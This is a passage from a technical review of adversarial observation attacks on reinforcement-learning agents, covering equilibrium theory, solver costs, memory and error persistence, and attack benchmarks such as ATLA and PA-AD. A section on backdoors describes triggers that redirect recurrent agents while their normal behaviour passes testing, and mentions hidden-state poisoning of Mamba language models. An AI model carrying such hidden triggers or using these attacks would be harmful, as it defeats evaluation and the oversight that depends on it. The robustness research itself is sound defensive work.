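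When the agent and the adversary in an SA-MDP both remember the full history, it no longer matters which of them commits to a policy first. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that a best history-dependent policy exists for any fixed distribution over starting states. They also prove that the policies with the highest guaranteed value are exactly those the agent can play in an equilibrium.

The proof starts with a limited number of steps, so that each side has finitely many complete plans, where a plan specifies what to do after every possible history. Von Neumann's minimax theorem gives an equilibrium in which each side picks a plan at random. Harold Kuhn's theorem then converts each random choice of plan into a policy that randomises step by step, provided neither player forgets anything. For tasks without a last step, the proof lets the number of steps grow and uses discounting to bound the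 rewards left out. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 1,000 steps adds less than 0.005 to the total.

*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* gives a comparable existence proof for POMDPs with uncertain probabilities, but only for a finite number of steps. In one of its examples, the agent can secure 66⅔ if its opponent must keep its first choice of probabilities, but only 65½ if the opponent can choose again later based on past observations. In the standard fully observable version, where the opponent's choices in different states are independent, being able to choose again makes no difference, because the agent doesn't need memory and so the opponent has no reason to change its choice. The opponent's observations can matter much more than its memory. In another of the paper's examples, letting the opponent see the agent's current action before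 choosing lowers the value from 150 to 30.

### No policy is best from every start

The existence proof fixes the distribution over starting states, and Theorem 2.2 of Kaplowitz and colleagues shows why this is necessary. Their counterexample is the three-state one, where A2 is the right action in S1 and A1 is the right action in the other two states.

A policy that was best from every start would have to earn a reward at every step from S3 and also earn something from S1. Suppose the agent starts in S1 and the adversary reports honestly. To earn anything, the agent must play A2 at some point, and until then its record contains only reports of "S1" and its own A1 actions. If the agent starts in S3 instead, the adversary can produce the same record by reporting "S1" every time, because A1 leaves the agent in S3. The agent then plays A2 when it should have played A1, and misses a reward. A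 longer memory wouldn't help, because the records are identical.

The designer therefore has to specify how likely each start is. A policy that is best for one set of probabilities may be poor for another.

### Computing the equilibrium

McMahan and colleagues had already modelled defence as a partially observable game in which the players take turns. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) classed observation attacks as one-sided partially observable games, in which the adversary sees the true state and the agent doesn't. Kaplowitz and colleagues used this kind of model in a method for computing equilibria in which both the agent and the adversary have memory.

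They adapted a solver that Horák and colleagues published in 2023 for one-sided games. That solver expects both players to act at the same time, whereas the agent in an SA-MDP acts after it receives the report. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore split each step into two:

1. In the true state s, the adversary picks a report from B(s), while the agent has only a dummy action. The game moves to a copy of s and delivers the report.
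2. In the copy, the agent picks a real action, while the adversary has only a dummy action. The environment then moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a).

Because each original step now takes two half-steps, the discount factor per half-step is √γ. The researchers also multiply each reward by 1/√γ, so a reward R at step t still counts for (√γ)²ᵗ⁺¹ · R/√γ = γᵗR. Each policy in the new game corresponds to exactly one policy in the original with the same return, so solving one game solves the other.

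The solver uses heuristic search value iteration, which keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of the game for each belief. The initial bounds are crude because the lower one assumes the lowest possible reward at every step and the upper one assumes the highest. The solver runs through the game many times, following the branches where the gap between the bounds matters most, and tightens both bounds by solving small optimisation problems. It stops when the gap at the starting belief is at most a chosen tolerance ε.

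The lower bound also gives the agent a policy whose value no adversary can push below that bound, and the upper bound gives the adversary a policy that no agent can beat by more than ε.

To follow its policy, the agent keeps a list with one number for each possible state. Each number is the return that the rest of the policy guarantees if that state is the true one. After each action and report, the agent moves to the list that the solver prepared for that case. It doesn't need to track a belief about the state, which it couldn't compute without knowing how the adversary chooses its reports. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on guessing the adversary's rule.

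### Atari Freeway

Kaplowitz and colleagues also solved 12 decisions of Freeway with an uncertain start. To create the uncertainty, they let the game run for random lengths of time before the agent took over, then searched for two starting screens that the adversary could pass off as each other. The adversary could change a screen by a Euclidean distance of up to 500, or about 2.7 grey levels per pixel if it spread the change evenly. The two screens were 487 apart, and the agent started from each with probability 1/2.

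| Setting | Agent's expected return |
|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.857 |
| Adversary, memory on both sides | 0.817 |
| Adversary, no memory on either side | about 0.759 |

The agent loses 0.098 to the adversary when neither side has memory and 0.040 when both do, so giving both sides memory removes about 59% of the loss. In the two-stage game, the agent's memory stopped helping once the adversary could remember too, but here much of the benefit remains. Kaplowitz and colleagues attribute this to the agent's ability to detect manipulation, though they don't isolate which parts of its record the agent uses.

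The solver's bounds on the figure with memory are tight, at 0.8166 and 0.8169. The memoryless figure, 0.759, is approximate and has no bounds. It may also differ from what a memoryless agent can guarantee, because a memoryless game may have no equilibrium. Memory is worth more than the table shows if the true guarantee is below 0.759, and less if a better memoryless policy exists.

Kaplowitz and colleagues note that giving both sides memory could, in theory, also have lowered the agent's return. This can happen when the memoryless figure is calculated on the assumption that the adversary commits first, as in the two-stage game, but not when both figures are guaranteed values. The 59% also comes from only one game and two starts, which the researchers picked because an adversary could make the agent confuse them, so it is not an estimate for other tasks.

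### The cost of an exact answer

The Freeway solution took only 2.07 seconds, because the researchers could merge game states that behave identically. Random games offer fewer such savings. Kaplowitz and colleagues timed their solver on games with four actions per step:

| Steps | States | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | under 0.01 s |
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 s |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.5 s |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52 s |
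| 10 | 3.1 million | 2,200 s |

Going from four steps to six multiplied the running time by roughly 19, going from six to eight by roughly 35, and going from eight to ten by roughly 42. Even if the factor stayed at 40, a 20-step game would take about 7,000 years on the same processor core. Storage would run out much sooner, since the ten-step game already needed 8.6 gigabytes.

A discount factor γ close to 1 makes the worst case even worse. The solver is guaranteed to stop because it treats beliefs within some distance D of each other as alike. For γ = 0.999, rewards that differ by at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the sufficient condition requires D to be below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. In practice the solver finished much sooner than this bound suggests, but the researchers recommend it only for short and moderate horizons. For larger tasks they suggest searching to a limited depth or training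 neural networks to estimate values, though either would lose the guarantee.

McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately best defence is NP-hard when observation attacks are possible, so a better exact algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty in general. The problem remains NP-hard when both sides must be memoryless, so giving up memory doesn't make it easy.

The problem is easier without observation attacks. If the agent sees the true state and a purely hostile attacker can change only states, actions or a finite set of possible rewards, computing a best defence takes polynomial time. Even when the attacker can falsify observations, computing the best attack on a fixed memoryless policy takes polynomial time, so an attacker who knows the policy has a much easier problem than the designer who had to choose it.

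Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke show in *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games* that hidden information creates this difficulty even with no opponent. In their game, one clause of a logical formula, such as "x or not-y or z", is secretly picked. The player, who doesn't know which clause it is, must give a truth value for each variable in turn and wins if the answers make that clause true. To be certain of winning, the player needs answers that satisfy the whole formula, and deciding whether such answers exist is a standard NP-hard problem. An agent under attack has a similar difficulty when a single response must suit every state that could have produced a report.

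Limiting the number of memory nodes makes the search finite but does not make it fast. For a given limit, Bose and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only polynomial storage but may take exponential time. With no limit on memory and no discounting, some of these problems are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every instance. The solver of Kaplowitz and colleagues avoids undecidability because discounting makes the distant future negligible and the solver accepts an error of ε.

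### Adversaries that remember earlier episodes

An adversary may also remember earlier runs of the task and adapt to the policies it has faced while the agent is still learning. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies a learner facing such an opponent. It evaluates the learner by policy regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best fixed policy from the start, given how the opponent would have reacted to that policy.

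If the opponent's memory is unlimited, no learning method can guarantee that average regret per episode shrinks to zero, because the opponent could punish one early choice in every later episode, whatever the learner did to improve. If the opponent reacts only to the learner's last m policies, Arora's algorithm keeps total regret over T episodes to roughly √T, so the average falls as 1/√T. The opponent's memory adds a term of only mH log T, where H is the number of steps in an episode. This term stays small because the algorithm keeps each policy for a stretch of episodes, which gives the opponent's reaction time to settle. A version of the guarantee also covers opponents whose memory has no cutoff but fades geometrically.

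These guarantees don't carry over directly to observation adversaries. Arora's opponent influences the true state, and its reactions must vary smoothly with the learner's policy. The proof also assumes that a short run of observations is enough to distinguish competing models of the environment, and an adversary that controls the observations may be able to prevent that.

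## How long one false observation affects later decisions

An adversary that falsifies a single observation can affect many decisions. The false observation changes the agent's hidden state, and every later hidden state depends on that one. It may also lead the agent to take a wrong action, which changes the true state of the environment. Removing the agent's memory prevents only the first of these effects.

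Let h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t)) be a recurrent policy's update, where h is the hidden state and x is the input. Suppose the input x(0) is wrong by a small amount ε and every later input is what it would have been anyway. After n steps, the error in the hidden state is approximately

J(n−1) · … · J(2) · J(1) · K · ε

where K is the derivative of f with respect to the input at step 0, and J(t) is its derivative with respect to the hidden state at step t. If the hidden state is a single number, the error shrinks at steps where J lies between −1 and 1, keeps its size where J is exactly 1 or −1, and grows elsewhere. If the hidden state is a vector, the Js are matrices, and the error can fade in some directions while it persists in others.

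### Memories that fade

The simplest case is a memory of one number with the update h′ = a·h + b·x, where J is always a and K is b. An error of ε in one input changes h by bε at first, then by abε, then by a²bε, and so on. With a = 0.9, the effect takes 44 steps to fall below 1% of its initial size, and with a = 0.5 it takes 7. If the input is wrong by ε at every step, the effects add up to bε(1 + a + a² + …) = bε/(1 − a). With a = 0.9 and b = 1, the total is ten times the error in each input.

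Setting b = 1 − a turns h into a running average in which older inputs count for less:

| a | Effect of one false reading, at most | Steps until it falls below 1% of that | Independent noise that remains | Constant error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5ε | 7 | 58% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.1ε | 44 | 23% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.01ε | 459 | 7% | 100% |

The noise column compares standard deviations. Averaging reduces independent noise because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but errors don't cancel when an adversary shifts every report in the same direction. With a = 0.9, a constant shift reaches 65% of its full effect after 10 steps and 90% after 22.

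The effect of one false reading depends on both b and how sharply the policy responds to small differences in h, so the small numbers in the second column do not necessarily mean a small effect on decisions. With the same a and both memories starting at zero, the memory with b = 1 always holds exactly 1/(1 − a) times as much as the running average. A policy that divides this memory by that factor before acting will make the same decisions as it would with the running average.

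Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, tested fading memories on a simulated robot arm that defends its goal in air hockey. The arm receives the puck's position 50 times a second but never its velocity, and it loses sight of the puck for up to half a second. They trained small policies to imitate a larger recurrent one. One had a memory of 64 numbers, each with its own learned decay factor a. The starting values of a ranged from about 0.61 to 0.99, which correspond to timescales of 40 milliseconds to 2 seconds, where a timescale is the time a trace takes to fall to 37% of its initial size.

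Fan and Obst added independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 mm to the visible puck positions. With a 400-millisecond blackout, the policy with linear memory saved 98.5% of shots with noise and 98.1% without it. Noise lowered the save rate of a policy with a gated memory similar to an LSTM from 96.8% to 92.9%. The experiment doesn't show why the linear memory performed better with noise, and Fan and Obst did not test biased or correlated errors, which an adversary would choose.

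Air hockey also shows how an error can grow in memory. While the puck is out of sight, the agent has to extrapolate its position, and any error in the estimated velocity moves the prediction further off at every step. Suppose the agent gets five readings before a blackout of 20 steps, and the last one is off by 5 mm. By the end of the blackout, its prediction is off by 105 mm if it calculates the velocity from the last two readings, but by 23 mm if it fits a straight line through all five.

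### Frame stacks and faint traces

A false reading remains unchanged in a stack of k frames for exactly k decisions, including the one made when it arrives. In a running average, its weight shrinks with each new observation.

A fading memory can behave almost like a stack. *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) considers recurrent models that bring any two hidden states closer together by at least a factor λ < 1 at each step, provided both receive the same input. Such a model can discard all but its last k inputs and its hidden state will change by at most ε, if

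k ≥ log(LB / ((1 − λ)ε)) / log(1/λ)

where B is the largest possible input and L limits how strongly an input affects the hidden state. With L = B = 1, λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, 66 inputs are enough. With λ = 0.99 it takes 917. These numbers are higher than those in the table because they allow for every older input being wrong, and because ε here is an absolute tolerance.

A small change in the hidden state can still change the action. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade, 2025) studies running averages as a memory for agents. Each observation is a list with a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere, and a is the share of the old average kept at each step. If two histories agree on the last m observations, their averages are at most √2·aᵐ apart. But if a is a fraction such as 9/10, any two different finite histories have different averages,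 so in exact arithmetic the agent never loses an old reading completely.

Eberhard and colleagues test this memory in a T-shaped maze. The agent sees a signal in the first cell, walks down a corridor and must turn the way the signal indicated when it reaches the junction. For a corridor of k cells, they set a = (k − 1)/k. With 100 cells, the signal has a weight of only about 0.4% in the average by the time the agent reaches the junction. The agent can still choose the right turn if its policy responds steeply to small differences. In their experiments, agents with this memory handled longer corridors than agents with frame stacks. An adversary that falsifies the signal thus determines the last action, even though the memory fades at every step.

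### What faster forgetting costs

Shortening the memory limits how long a false reading can do harm, but the agent also loses true readings that it needs. When Fan and Obst erased the hidden state of the large air-hockey policy as it lost sight of the puck, its save rate with a 400-millisecond blackout fell from 96.0% to 50.2%. Among the smaller policies, one with a stack of ten puck readings saved 86.0% of shots with the same blackout, compared with 98.3% for the linear memory and 44.4% for no memory. The stack covers 200 milliseconds, so by halfway through the blackout it held no readings from before the puck disappeared.

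Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, measured a similar trade-off in LSTMs. They define recovery time as the number of steps after a disturbance ends until the output stays within a chosen tolerance of what it would have been otherwise. They also derive an upper limit on recovery time from the network's weights, a kind of certificate discussed in a later section.

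Their main test used an LSTM that predicts the water levels in two connected tanks from the current level readings and the pump setting. They raised both readings by 1.0, on a 0-to-10 scale, for about ten steps. A penalty during training made the network recover faster, but stronger penalties made its ordinary predictions less accurate. Training on data with random false pulses also shortened recovery, though by less, and sometimes made the network better at resisting the disturbance itself.

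Yoshihara and colleagues expect the loss of accuracy to be larger on tasks that depend more on long-term memory. Their network predicts the levels but doesn't control the pump, so the test leaves out errors that affect an agent's later observations through its own actions.

### Latches

With a = 1, an error never fades. For example, in the running sum of an inertial reference system, one wrong entry shifts every later total by the same amount.

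A latch is a memory that moves to one of two values and stays there, such as a record that a door is open. A simple one is h′ = tanh(2h + x), where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With no input, h settles at either −0.96 or +0.96. Let −0.96 stand for "closed" and +0.96 for "open", and suppose the memory is at "closed" when a single false reading arrives:

- If the reading is 1.9, h rises to just below zero and then returns to "closed" over the next several steps.
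- If the reading is 2.0, h rises to just above zero, and the update carries it on to "open", where it stays.

Near either resting value, J is about 0.17, so a small error shrinks by 83% at each step and the memory appears to forget very quickly. Near zero, J is about 2, so small errors grow. The product of derivatives describes only small errors around one particular history, so it can't rule out a larger error that moves the memory into a different state.

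A strong enough honest reading can reset this latch, but the agent has to get one. If it has recorded the door as open and walked away, it may never observe the door again. (A false entry in the written notes that some language-model agents keep can persist in the same way.)

An LSTM can preserve a stored record by holding a forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0. If a false reading makes the gates erase a true record, the agent has nothing to restore it from. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) reports a related weakness in recurrent language models whose rate of forgetting depends on the input. In these models, a short phrase can overwrite much of the hidden state.

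### Beliefs

Suppose an agent keeps an estimate of whether a door is open. The door doesn't move, and the agent assumes its sensor is right 90% of the time. Each report of "open" multiplies the odds that the door is open by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each report of "closed" divides them by 9. If the door is closed, one false report moves even odds to 9 to 1 in favor of open, and one correct report moves them back to even.

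Each report raises or lowers the log-odds by ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so the log-odds are a memory with a = 1 and the false report stays in the sum forever. But honest reports soon outweigh it. After one false report and three honest ones, the odds are 81 to 1 in favour of the truth. Four honest reports would have made them 6,561 to 1, but the difference hardly matters for most decisions.

The agent can recover this way only if it allows for error in its readings. If it treats a reading as certain, the odds against the alternative become infinite and no later report can lower them, so an adversary that can fake such a reading needs to do so only once. The driving agent in the first section came close to treating a reading as certain when it ruled out a cell because its sensor supposedly never erred by two cells.

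Beliefs also fade when the world can change. If the door switches between open and closed with probability p at each step, each step without a reading multiplies the belief's distance from 50% by 1 − 2p. With p = 0.05 this factor is 0.9, as in the running average, and a belief of 90% falls to 64% after ten steps without a reading. With p = 0.5, the door's state is random at every step and old readings carry no information about it.

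*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) made this link between beliefs and linear memories precise. When each state leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one, the update to the logarithm of the belief is linear. If the state occasionally makes an irregular jump, with probability proportional to a small number ε, a memory that averages the log-evidence with a = 1 − δ can still identify the true state nearly as well as the exact belief. This memory also rearranges its entries at each step to follow the expected change of state.

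The right δ depends on how often the jumps occur. In a two-state example with a 90% sensor, Zhao and colleagues got good results with δ = 0.7/ln(1/ε). If one step in 30 is irregular (ε = 1/30), this gives a ≈ 0.79, and a false reading takes 20 steps to fall below 1% of its first effect. If only one step in 250 is irregular, a ≈ 0.87 and the same decline takes 34 steps. A longer memory therefore works better in a more predictable world, but it also keeps a false reading for longer. Zhao and colleagues chose δ for random sensor errors, so there is no reason to expect it to be best against an adversary.

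### Persistence through the environment

A memoryless agent does not retain a false report after acting on it, but the effects of the action remain. If a false report makes the car turn at the wrong cell and hit a wall, an accurate report at the next step cannot undo the crash.

The effect can also fade gradually, just as it does in a hidden state. Suppose a drone has to hover over a mark, and at each step its memoryless policy moves it back by 10% of its reported distance from the mark. If its true distance is s and the report is off by ε, the new distance is

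s′ = s − 0.1(s + ε) = 0.9s − 0.1ε

Apart from the sign, this is the running average with a = 0.9. One false report pushes the drone off by 0.1ε, and the error takes 44 steps to fall below 1% of that. If the adversary shifts every report by ε, the drone ends up hovering ε from the mark. The policy stores nothing, so the error persists only through the drone's position.

In other tasks the error grows. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly two nearly identical runs of the same simulated robot drift apart. They used the Lyapunov exponent, which is the average growth rate λ when a small difference grows as e^(λt). The runs converge if the exponent is negative, but if it is positive and the system's motion stays within limits, the system is chaotic and tiny differences eventually lead to very different behaviour.

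The policies were trained with two standard methods, SAC and TD3, and had no memory. The exponents were negative on three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and positive on four harder tasks with a two-legged walker and a running "cheetah". In one example, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made the rewards diverge clearly after about 50 steps. When the robots took no actions, the exponents were about zero, so the growth of small differences came from the policies' control of the robots.

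Young and Pugeault made these small changes to the true state and left the observations accurate. A false observation can start the same process by causing a slightly different action, which puts the robot in a slightly different state. If the motion is chaotic, later accurate observations won't return the robot to its original course.

Dreamer V3, which has a recurrent memory, was chaotic even on the simple tasks. Its exponent was 0.169 on the walker's standing task, which means a small difference doubles about every four steps, and 0.025 on the pole-balancing task, where doubling takes about 28 steps. These results don't show that memory causes chaos, because Dreamer V3 also learns a model of its environment and differs from SAC and TD3 in much of its training. Adding a penalty for diverging predictions cut the exponent on the standing task to 0.065 with almost no loss of reward, so a recurrent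 policy can be less sensitive than this.

A robot's motion can diverge after a disturbance without a lasting loss of reward. On the simple tasks, Dreamer V3's rewards converged again after a small disturbance, even though the robot's exact movements did not. The harm lasts when the reward depends on details of the motion that the policy can't restore.

### Triggers with delayed effects

The clearest demonstrations of lasting harm through a hidden state come from backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the agent's training. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM agent to cross a grid with holes in it while seeing only the cells around it. Training normally rewarded the agent for reaching the top right corner. If a coloured patch had appeared in its view, even for one step, training rewarded it for going to the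 top left instead.

In one demonstration, the agent turned toward the attacker's corner when the patch appeared at step 12, and kept heading there after the patch vanished. Without the patch, the backdoored agent and an ordinary one both reached the correct corner in 93% to 95% of trials on the 17 × 17 grids used for training, so a user who tested only normal behaviour would have seen little difference.

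| Test grid | Reaches the attacker's corner after the patch |
|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 7 holes | 54.9% |
| 11 × 11, 11 holes | 90.6% |
| 15 × 15, 15 holes | 97.6% |
| 27 × 27, 27 holes | 99.6% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that on the smallest grid, the LSTM may not have settled into its normal state before the patch appeared.

The researchers then compared the numbers in both agents' hidden states over 350 runs, with the patch shown at step 12. In the ordinary agent, some numbers jumped and soon returned to their normal range, while others hardly changed, and the agent still reached the right corner. The backdoored agent also had numbers that moved and stayed at their new level. When the researchers changed some of these by hand, the agent switched destinations but continued to avoid the holes. Its goal therefore seemed to depend on a few numbers in the hidden state, separate from those it used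 to steer.

The backdoor could also switch on without the patch. On an empty 23 × 23 grid, the backdoored agent went to the attacker's corner. The relevant numbers shifted between steps 23 and 30, after a sequence of ordinary observations and actions. The recorded success rate was 0% over 1,000 trials, but an empty grid is the same every time, so the trials repeated a single failure. In another run, ordinary observations switched the backdoor off after the patch had turned it on.

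*A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single patch with a pattern spread over several observations, and lets the attacker set how long the effect lasts. The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on a cloud job-scheduling task. A monitor that checks each observation separately could miss such a trigger, because the signal is in the sequence of observations.

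An observation adversary can't install a backdoor, because it has no control over training. But the ordinary agent's recovery is only weak evidence of safety, since Yang and colleagues didn't design the patch to disrupt that agent. They expect some tasks to produce latches even in agents trained without a backdoor, such as a grid where the agent must remember to make a long U-turn out of a dead end. An adversary would then only have to find a false observation, or a short series of them, that flips a latch the agent needs for its task.

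## What trained recurrent policies have shown under attack

An adversary can learn which false observations do damage by trial and error, just as the agent learned its task. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained adversaries this way and tested them on agents with and without memory. The memoryless agents used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action from the current observation. The agents with memory used a DRQN, which replaces one layer of that network with an LSTM. None of the agents was trained against an adversary.

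On MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the learned attack reduced the DQN agents' return by 28.5% on average and the DRQN agent's by 16.8%. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the reductions were 16.8% and 14.5%. Russo and Proutiere concluded that policies with memory seem to be more robust in general.

The comparison used only three DQN policies and one DRQN policy for each task, so the small gap on CartPole could easily be due to chance. The test also favoured the DRQN agent, because the adversary chose each false observation based only on the current true state, while the strongest attack on a recurrent policy also depends on the policy's hidden state. When Zhang and colleagues tested LSTM agents in 2021, they gave the learned adversary an LSTM as well.

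### Training the agent and the adversary in turn

Zhang and colleagues also used learned adversaries to train their agents. Their procedure, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), starts with an untrained agent and an untrained adversary and repeats two steps:

1. Keep the adversary fixed and train the agent. The agent acts on the adversary's false reports, collects rewards, and updates its policy to earn more.
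2. Keep the agent fixed and train the adversary. At each time step the adversary's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, so it learns to make the agent earn less.

In the first step the adversary is fixed, so the agent faces a POMDP and needs a memory. The adversary is a neural network that takes the true state and outputs a small change to it, and the program clips the result to stay within B(s). The adversary doesn't need access to the agent's network, because it can learn from the states and rewards that follow the observations it gives the agent.

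The agent and the adversary both learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that keeps each change to a policy small. In the experiments, each made only one update before the other's turn, so neither found its best response to the other. ATLA therefore only approximates training against the worst adversary. It also takes longer: on three of their four tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained ATLA agents for 5 million time steps and ordinary agents for 2 million. They found that longer training did not help ordinary agents against strong attacks.

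A designer training an agent in a simulator could use the true state, even though the agent won't see it later. Zhang and colleagues tried this and got worse agents than when they trained on the corrupted observations.

### The 2021 experiment

The four tasks use robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant and the HalfCheetah runner. An observation has 11 numbers for Hopper, 17 for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 111 for Ant. At every step, the adversary may shift all of these numbers, each by up to 0.075 on Hopper, 0.05 on Walker2d, and 0.15 on HalfCheetah and Ant.

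Training results vary a lot from run to run, so Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each setting, ranked them by their lowest return under four of the simpler attacks, and kept the median one. That agent faced six types of attack. One adds random noise. Another uses the agent's own value estimates to find a harmful corrupted observation. A third, the maximal action difference attack, looks for the corrupted observation that changes the agent's action most. The "snooping" attack does the same to an imitation of the agent and passes the resulting observation to the real one. Robust Sarsa trains 30 versions of a separate estimate of each action's value and uses them to steer the agent toward bad actions. For the sixth attack, the learned adversary, the researchers trained 100 to 200 versions per agent with different settings and reported the most damaging.

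The table gives each agent's average return under the attack that lowered it most. "Smoothness" means that training penalised the agent when a small change in the observation led to a large change in its action.

| Training | Network | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Feedforward | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| Plain | LSTM | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
| ATLA | Feedforward | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
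| ATLA | LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| Smoothness | Feedforward | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| ATLA and smoothness | LSTM | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

A feedforward network has no memory. Without an attack, the plain agents earned returns between 2,785 and 7,117. In the examples Zhang and colleagues illustrate, a strongly negative return means the attack made the robot run backward.

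### Memory without adversarial training

With plain training, the LSTM agents did slightly better than the feedforward ones on three tasks and worse on HalfCheetah. All eight agents lost most of their return. Zhang and colleagues concluded that an LSTM does not make an agent robust unless the agent is also trained to be robust.

The simpler attacks give a very different impression. These are the returns of the two plain HalfCheetah agents:

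| Attack | Feedforward | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,117 | 5,609 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,836 | 4,768 |
| Snooping | 1,637 | 4,088 |
| Robust Sarsa | 489 | 2,899 |
| Learned adversary | −660 | −886 |

Someone who ran only the first two attacks would conclude that memory had made this agent far more robust. Memory probably helps against these attacks because they distort one decision at a time. An LSTM's action depends partly on older inputs, so changing the latest observation moves it less. A learned adversary can build up an error in the hidden state over many steps, and the advantage disappears. Russo and Proutiere's adversary had no memory of its own to track the agent's memory, which may explain some of the resilience they found.

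### Memory with adversarial training

With ATLA, the LSTM agent has a higher average return than the feedforward agent on all four tasks. On HalfCheetah, the gap of 315 could easily be chance, because each agent was tested on 50 episodes and returns varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2,097 for the feedforward agent and 1,488 for the LSTM agent. The gaps on the other three tasks are too large to be chance.

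But these standard deviations come from repeated runs of one agent, so they don't measure how much agents with the same training differ. Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread across the 21 agents, but they do report how one LSTM agent changed during training. Under the robust Sarsa attack, their Hopper agent with ATLA and smoothness earned 3,181 when training was 80% complete and 2,244 at the end. That drop of 937 is almost four times the gap between the two ATLA agents on Hopper.

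Whether the feedforward or LSTM agent does better also depends on the attack. On HalfCheetah, the feedforward ATLA agent did better than the LSTM agent against the learned adversary, 2,709 to 2,485, and ranked lower only because robust Sarsa hurt it more. On Hopper, the feedforward agent did better against robust Sarsa, 2,329 to 1,567, but worse against the learned adversary.

The LSTM agents with ATLA also earned more when nobody attacked them, so part of their lead may reflect better control of the robot in general. One way to allow for this is to compare the share of the unattacked return that each agent kept under its worst attack:

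| ATLA agent | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 38% | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| LSTM | 35% | 82% | 13% | 43% |

By this measure the LSTM has a clear advantage only on Walker2d and Ant.

The LSTM and feedforward networks differed in more than memory. Zhang and colleagues tuned the learning rates separately for each, and the LSTM policies ended up with rates two and a half to six times higher. Separate tuning is reasonable, since a good rate for one network may be poor for another, but the search for the LSTM was smaller, which could have held it back. The LSTM networks were also larger, with about 33,000 weights in the recurrent layer compared with about 4,000 in the corresponding feedforward layer. A feedforward network of the same size would have shown whether the extra capacity mattered.

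The best agents in the experiment combined ATLA, an LSTM and the smoothness penalty. The experiment had no feedforward agent with both ATLA and the penalty, so it doesn't show how much worse the best agents would have done without memory. Adding the penalty to the LSTM agent with ATLA raised its worst return from 716 to 3,765 on Ant and from 2,485 to 4,806 on HalfCheetah. On both tasks, a feedforward agent with the penalty but no adversarial training did better than the LSTM agent with ATLA alone.

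An LSTM gave little protection by itself, but it probably helped on some tasks when the agent trained against an adversary that was also learning. The experiment can't separate the LSTM's effect from the effects of network size, tuning and chance differences between training runs.

### A stronger attack on the same agents

The worst return that a set of adversaries achieves is only an upper limit on the guaranteed value, because a better adversary may do more damage. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced a better adversary, PA-AD, which divides the attack into two parts. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, picks a target action for the agent. An "actor" then uses the agent's own network to compute the permitted false report that brings the agent's action closest to the target. On Ant, the director chooses only the 8 numbers of an action, whereas the earlier learned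 adversary chose all 111 numbers of an observation. However, the attacker needs access to the agent's network.

This attack did much more damage to the agents that Zhang and colleagues had found most robust:

| Agent and attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ATLA and smoothness: worst of the six earlier attacks | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |
| Same agent: PA-AD | 1,232 | 1,224 | 220 | 2,576 |
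| Feedforward, smoothness only: worst of the six earlier attacks | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| Same agent: PA-AD | 856 | 1,042 | −1,296 | 2,512 |

The LSTM agents kept their lead, but on HalfCheetah it shrank from 1,778 to 64. On Ant, the LSTM agent's return was 94% lower than under the earlier attacks. Those attacks had included hundreds of adversaries, but nearly all were versions of the same two methods, so the tests had given a very misleading idea of the agent's worst case.

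Agents trained in alternation with PA-AD were more robust than those trained with the earlier adversary. Their lowest returns under the five attacks in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* were 1,529 on Hopper, 2,248 on Walker2d, 2,986 on Ant and 3,840 on HalfCheetah.

### Memoryless agents in a 2025 test

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, trained new agents on the same four tasks, with the same limits on the adversary. They used LSTM networks for several PPO agents, including those with ATLA, and compared them with memoryless agents, which act on the current observation alone. The memoryless agents were trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience and so needs fewer time steps than PPO. Each agent faced eight attacks, including versions of the learned adversary and PA-AD.

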